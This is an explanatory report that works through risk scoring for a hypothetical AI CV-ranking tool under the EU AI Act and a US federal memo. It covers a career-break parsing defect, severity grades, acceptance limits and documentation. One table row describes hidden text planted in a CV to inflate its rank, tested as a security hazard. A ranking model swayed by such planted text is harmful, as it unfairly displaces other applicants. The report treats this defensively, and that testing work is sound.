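In spring 2028 the firm sells version 3.0 to a regional government in the EU, which receives 25,000 applicants a year, and to a US federal agency, which receives 15,000. Both mainly interview the people the tool shortlists. The tool is therefore high-risk in the EU and high-impact at the agency. The region must write a FRIA because it is a public body, and the agency must complete an AI impact assessment. The AI Act does not govern the agency's hiring in the United States, but the firm keeps one risk file for both customers because the same faults would affect both groups of applicants.

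### One defect, counted four ways

The tool first extracts the jobs and dates from each CV. Punzi and colleagues describe this step as difficult because people lay out and phrase their CVs differently, and they found few studies that examine it separately. Suppose a version the firm is still testing sometimes drops every job before a career break of more than a year. An affected applicant then seems to have little experience and misses the shortlist.

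The firm estimates a 0.5% chance that this defect wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. With 40,000 applicants a year, that makes about 200 people. All of them belong to the 4,000 applicants with long career breaks, so the same defect produces very different figures:

| What the firm counts | Result |
|---|---|
| The chance that it wrongly rejects any one applicant | 0.5% |
| The chance for an applicant with a long career break | 5% |
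| The chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a year | More than 99.99% |
| The expected number of wrongful rejections in a year | 200 |

The third figure assumes that errors are independent and is calculated as 1 − (1 − 0.005)^40,000. At least one wrongful rejection becomes more likely than not after 139 applicants. After 919 applicants, who would arrive in about nine days, the chance is 99%.

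The second and fourth rows are the most useful for the file because they show who carries the risk and how many people it affects.

### A complete record for discrimination

The firm grades severity from 1 to 4 and defines each grade before using it. For discrimination, grade 1 is a delay without a lost opportunity, grade 2 is a lost opportunity that the employer can still restore, grade 3 is one that nobody can restore, and grade 4 is lasting exclusion from an occupation or the loss of a livelihood.

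| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard H-12 | The software can drop jobs that came before a career break of more than a year |
| Scenario | A nurse with twelve years' experience returns after three years of caring for a parent. The tool treats her as a beginner and ranks her 31st of 80. The recruiter reads 15 CVs and fills the post |
| People affected | 4,000 applicants a year with long breaks, 2,800 of them women. Some took the break because of illness |
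| Right and legal question | Non-discrimination on grounds of sex and disability. The firm's lawyers see no justification for a reading error, so the firm must correct every such error it can |
| Severity | 3. The applicant cannot recover the chance once the employer fills the post. It is above 2 because applicants rarely learn of the error, and below 4 because they can apply elsewhere |
| Probability before controls | The defect wrongly excluded 100 of 2,000 past applicants with long breaks, or 5%. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 6%, or 160 to 240 people a year |
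| Acceptability criterion, approved 1 February 2028 | The whole 95% interval must lie below 0.5% of applicants with long breaks. Recruiters who read the same 2,000 applications by hand passed over 1% because of the break |
| Controls | The firm corrects how the software reads dates. CVs with unclear dates go to a recruiter without a rank. The manual describes the remaining error |
| Test report T-63, signed 20 April 2028 | Testers submitted 4,000 new CVs twice, with and without the break. In 8 cases the tool shortlisted only the version without it. The reverse never happened. The rate is 0.2%, with an interval from 0.09% to 0.39% |
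| Residual risk | About 8 people a year, and between 3 and 16. Severity is still 3. The result is within the limit, and the firm found no further feasible change to the design, so it accepts the risk |
| Sign-off | The head of product signed on 27 April 2028, after a tester from another team had repeated the calculation. The next review is due within a year |

The controls cut the number of people wrongly rejected by 96%, from 200 to 8, but the improvement is visible only in the counts because none of the grades would change. Severity stays at 3. If the lowest probability grade covers everything under 1%, the defect gets that grade before and after, since the chance per applicant falls from 0.5% to 0.02%. If the event is at least one wrongful rejection in a year, the defect gets the highest grade before and after, since the chance falls only to 99.97%.

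The 0.5% limit is open to challenge. The draft risk management standard (sample pages from iTeh Standards) directs providers to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art when deciding whether a system is suitable for sale. Comparing the tool with human recruiters is one way to do this. But if those recruiters are prejudiced against people with career breaks, doing twice as well as them is a low standard.

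The severity grade also depends on how widely employers use the tool. The defect is systematic, so an applicant whose CV triggers it would probably be affected every time they applied through the tool. If most hospitals in the region bought the tool, the nurse might be unable to find work in her occupation, and the firm would have to raise the grade to 4.

### Four further dimensions

The firm assesses four other kinds of risk in the same way, defining severity grades separately for each. In the file, each row of this table would have its own full record.

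| Dimension and hazard | Severity | People affected a year after controls | Criterion fixed beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy: support staff can read CVs in the error log | 2 | 400 | The log deletes all CV text within 24 hours | Met in all 60 logs checked |
| Security: hidden text in one CV raises its rank and pushes out another applicant | 3 | About 5, at most 8, if 200 applicants try it | The whole 95% interval for undetected texts must lie below 5% | Met: 12 of 500 planted texts went undetected |
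| Access: the upload form fails with a screen reader | 3 | None observed, but up to 3 of 100 users | Every test session must succeed | Met in 100 sessions |
| Human oversight: recruiters never look below the shortlist, so errors stand | 3 | The firm cannot count these separately | Recruiters open ten further CVs for at least 90% of vacancies | Failed, then met |

In the first trial of human oversight, recruiters opened ten further CVs for only 46 of 60 vacancies, or 77%. The firm changed the screen so that recruiters cannot send invitations until they have opened the extra CVs, and in a second trial they opened them for all 60 vacancies. The log records only that they opened the files, so the firm also needs to ask some recruiters whether they read them.

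### Judging the overall residual risk

On 1 February, the firm had also set two limits for the tool as a whole. The firm's best estimate of how many people unfairly lose the chance of a job must not exceed 20 a year. The total must not exceed 30 a year if every figure is at the upper end of its range.

The best estimates are 8 people for discrimination, 5 for security and none for access, for a total of 13. The upper figures are 16, 8 and 3, or 27 in total. The firm can add these numbers because all of these people suffer the same kind of loss. It judges the 400 people in the privacy row separately because having a CV that support staff can read for a day is a different kind of harm.

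The firm also looks for people who face several of the hazards. For example, an applicant who lost their sight and spent two years in rehabilitation may have a career break and use a screen reader. The firm therefore tests some CVs and upload sessions together, finds no further failures and accepts the overall residual risk.

A market surveillance authority could still decide that the limits of 20 and 30 are too high.

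### Three versions of the file

Suppose the firm had written up this work in one of three ways:

- **Version 1** has a single line: "Overall risk: 2 out of 4, low."
- **Version 2** has five grades: discrimination 3, privacy 2, security 3, access 3 and oversight 3. It gives no reasons. An organisation could end up with something similar if it kept only the ratings from a tool such as the Catalan authority's free software.
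- **Version 3** has the same five grades, each tied to hazards, criteria and evidence as in the records above.

None of these grades breaks a rule in itself, because neither the EU nor the United States prescribes a scoring scale. Gasiola and colleagues found that the European Commission gave no specific method for calculating risk in its 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines. That could change, because guidelines on the requirements themselves are still to come. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk.

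| Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(5), each hazard | Names no hazards | Names kinds of harm, but no hazards | Met, if the authority accepts the limits |
| Article 9(5), overall | A grade without a rule for accepting it | No overall judgement | Met, on the same condition |
| Article 9(8), testing | No metrics, limits or tests | No metrics, limits or tests | Met for the hazards in the file |
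| Annex IV | Lacks nearly everything | Lacks nearly everything | Covers risk management and part of the testing. Lacks the rest, such as dataset records |
| Article 27, for the region | None of the six elements | A weak start on the risks of harm | Useful for affected groups, risks and oversight. Lacks the region's own process, timing and complaints procedure |
| M-25-21, potential impacts | No impacts | Headings without evidence | Good evidence on the tool. Lacks the agency's own applicants and staff |
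| M-25-21, independent review | Nothing to review | Very little to review | Lacks comments from a reviewer inside the agency |
| M-25-21, risk acceptance | No signature | No signature | Lacks the signature of an agency official |

#### Article 9

Version 1 comes closest to meeting the requirement that the overall residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", as the European Commission's page puts it. If the firm had decided in advance to accept any tool graded 2 or lower, the single grade would at least record a judgement. It would still leave out the residual risk "associated with each hazard", which the same sentence on the page covers.

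Although Version 2 separates the kinds of harm, its discrimination grade still covers several hazards, including the dropped jobs and the shortage of older people's CVs in the training data. A 3 for discrimination does not show which of these the firm tested or whether it accepted either. A firm with only one hazard per dimension could argue that its grades match its hazards, but it would still need a rule for accepting each grade and tests to satisfy Article 9(8).

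Version 3 meets the testing rule because the firm approved the criterion on 1 February, before it signed the test report on 20 April. The firm knew about the earlier version's 5% error rate when it set the limit, but this is legitimate because it used the limit to test the corrected software on new CVs.

#### Annex IV

Article 11, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires technical documentation that can "demonstrate" compliance, which a grade without evidence cannot do. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts" and dated, signed test reports, so the first two versions would fail even if every grade were correct.

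Annex IV also covers decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions, and Version 3 leaves out one such decision. Sending CVs with unclear dates to a recruiter protects applicants with career breaks, but doing this for 2% of CVs would give recruiters 800 more to read a year. The firm should record why it chose 2% and how many errors a higher or lower share would have caused.

#### Article 27

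The region cannot submit the firm's file as its FRIA, but it can use the firm's error rate to calculate its own figure. If 2,500 of its applicants each year have long career breaks, the tool would wrongly reject about 5 of them, with a range of 2 to 10.

That figure does not show whether people who took a break because of illness do worse than those who took one to care for a child. To find out, the region may need health data, which EU law protects especially strictly. Providers of high-risk systems already had a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus extended it to deployers. The region may rely on it only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards, so it should first check whether test CVs would answer the question.

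#### M-25-21

The agency's assessment must cover errors that nobody notices. Vought lists cases in which an AI application "silently declines to take an action" among the risks from AI. The nurse's case fits this description well, because the recruiter never learns that a suitable applicant is missing.

The firm assumed that one in ten applicants had a long career break. Suppose the agency recruits many military spouses, who often move and change jobs, and finds that one in four of its own applicants had such a break. With 3,750 of these applicants instead of 1,500, the tool would wrongly reject seven or eight of them a year instead of three. The firm's score for discrimination would be the same in both cases.

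Once the agency tells the firm, the firm must also reopen its overall judgement. Across both customers, 6,250 applicants now have long breaks. The best estimate of how many people unfairly lose the chance of a job rises from 13 to about 18, which is still within the limit of 20. The upper estimate rises from 27 to about 36, which exceeds the limit of 30. The firm must reduce the risk further or test on more CVs to see whether the upper estimate is too high.

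The record compares the tool with recruiters who worked for someone else, so the agency should have its own staff read a sample of the test CVs.

The last two items in the table must come from inside the agency, so no provider can supply them. An IT security rating cannot replace the official's signature, because the memo separates the acceptance of AI risk from the process for authorising agency information systems.

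#### What the grades add

Version 3 would meet the same requirements without its five grades, as long as the firm kept the written reasons. Compliance depends on the evidence, so deleting the records and keeping the grades would leave the firm with version 2.

With 60 hazards in a file, the grades still help the firm decide which to examine first and help an auditor choose a sample. They can also help an agency keep risk management proportionate to the risk expected from a use, as M-25-21 reminds agencies to do. An agency with 30 AI tools could give those graded 3 or 4 more testing than the law requires, as long as every high-impact tool received the minimum.

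### Questions for the third version

Version 3 could still be wrong. An auditor who had checked that its documents exist would have good reason to ask the firm:

1. **Who chose the limit of 0.5%, and what would have led them to reject the tool?** If nobody can describe a result that would have stopped the sale, the limit probably had little influence.
2. **What do the eight failed CVs have in common?** Suppose all eight have breaks of more than ten years, and the test contained only 40 such CVs. The error rate for that group would be 20%, although the average is 0.2%.
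3. **Do the 4,000 CVs resemble those of real applicants?** A test on neatly formatted CVs in one language would reveal little about scanned documents or CVs from abroad.
4. **Would another assessor also grade the severity 3?** The firm should have someone grade it without seeing the first answer and keep both sets of reasons.
5. **Do customers use the controls that the firm tested?** If the region has switched off the referral of unclear CVs to recruiters, the residual risk in the file describes a different product.
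6. **How did the firm find errors after the sale?** Few rejected applicants will complain about a mistake they cannot see, so the firm needs to resubmit a sample of real CVs with corrected dates.

The second question is the one most likely to change the result. The firm can answer it in an afternoon by reading eight CVs.

### A checklist for defensible scoring

Before relying on a risk score, its author should be able to confirm that the file does the following:

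- **Anchors each grade.** It describes every grade in words and with an example, and explains why the neighbouring grades do not fit.
- **Defines the event.** It states whether a probability refers to one applicant, one group or one year, and gives the expected number of people affected.
- **Keeps rights separate.** It never averages grades across rights. Numbers of people can be added if they suffer the same kind of harm.
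- **States the uncertainty.** It gives the amount of data and a range, and says so where no reliable figure exists.
- **Sets the limit first.** It contains a dated criterion for each hazard and another for the whole system, with the reasons for both.
- **Links to evidence.** It leads from each grade to a hazard, a control and a signed test report for the version in use.
- **Includes a second opinion.** Someone other than the author has checked the grade. Mantelero's guide for EU-funded researchers has one questionnaire for researchers and another for reviewers, and a firm could divide the work in the same way.
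- **Lists the triggers for rescoring.** These should include a new version, a new use and a change in the people affected. For the ranking tool, one trigger would be a share of applicants with long career breaks above 12%, because beyond that point the upper estimate exceeds the overall limit of 30.
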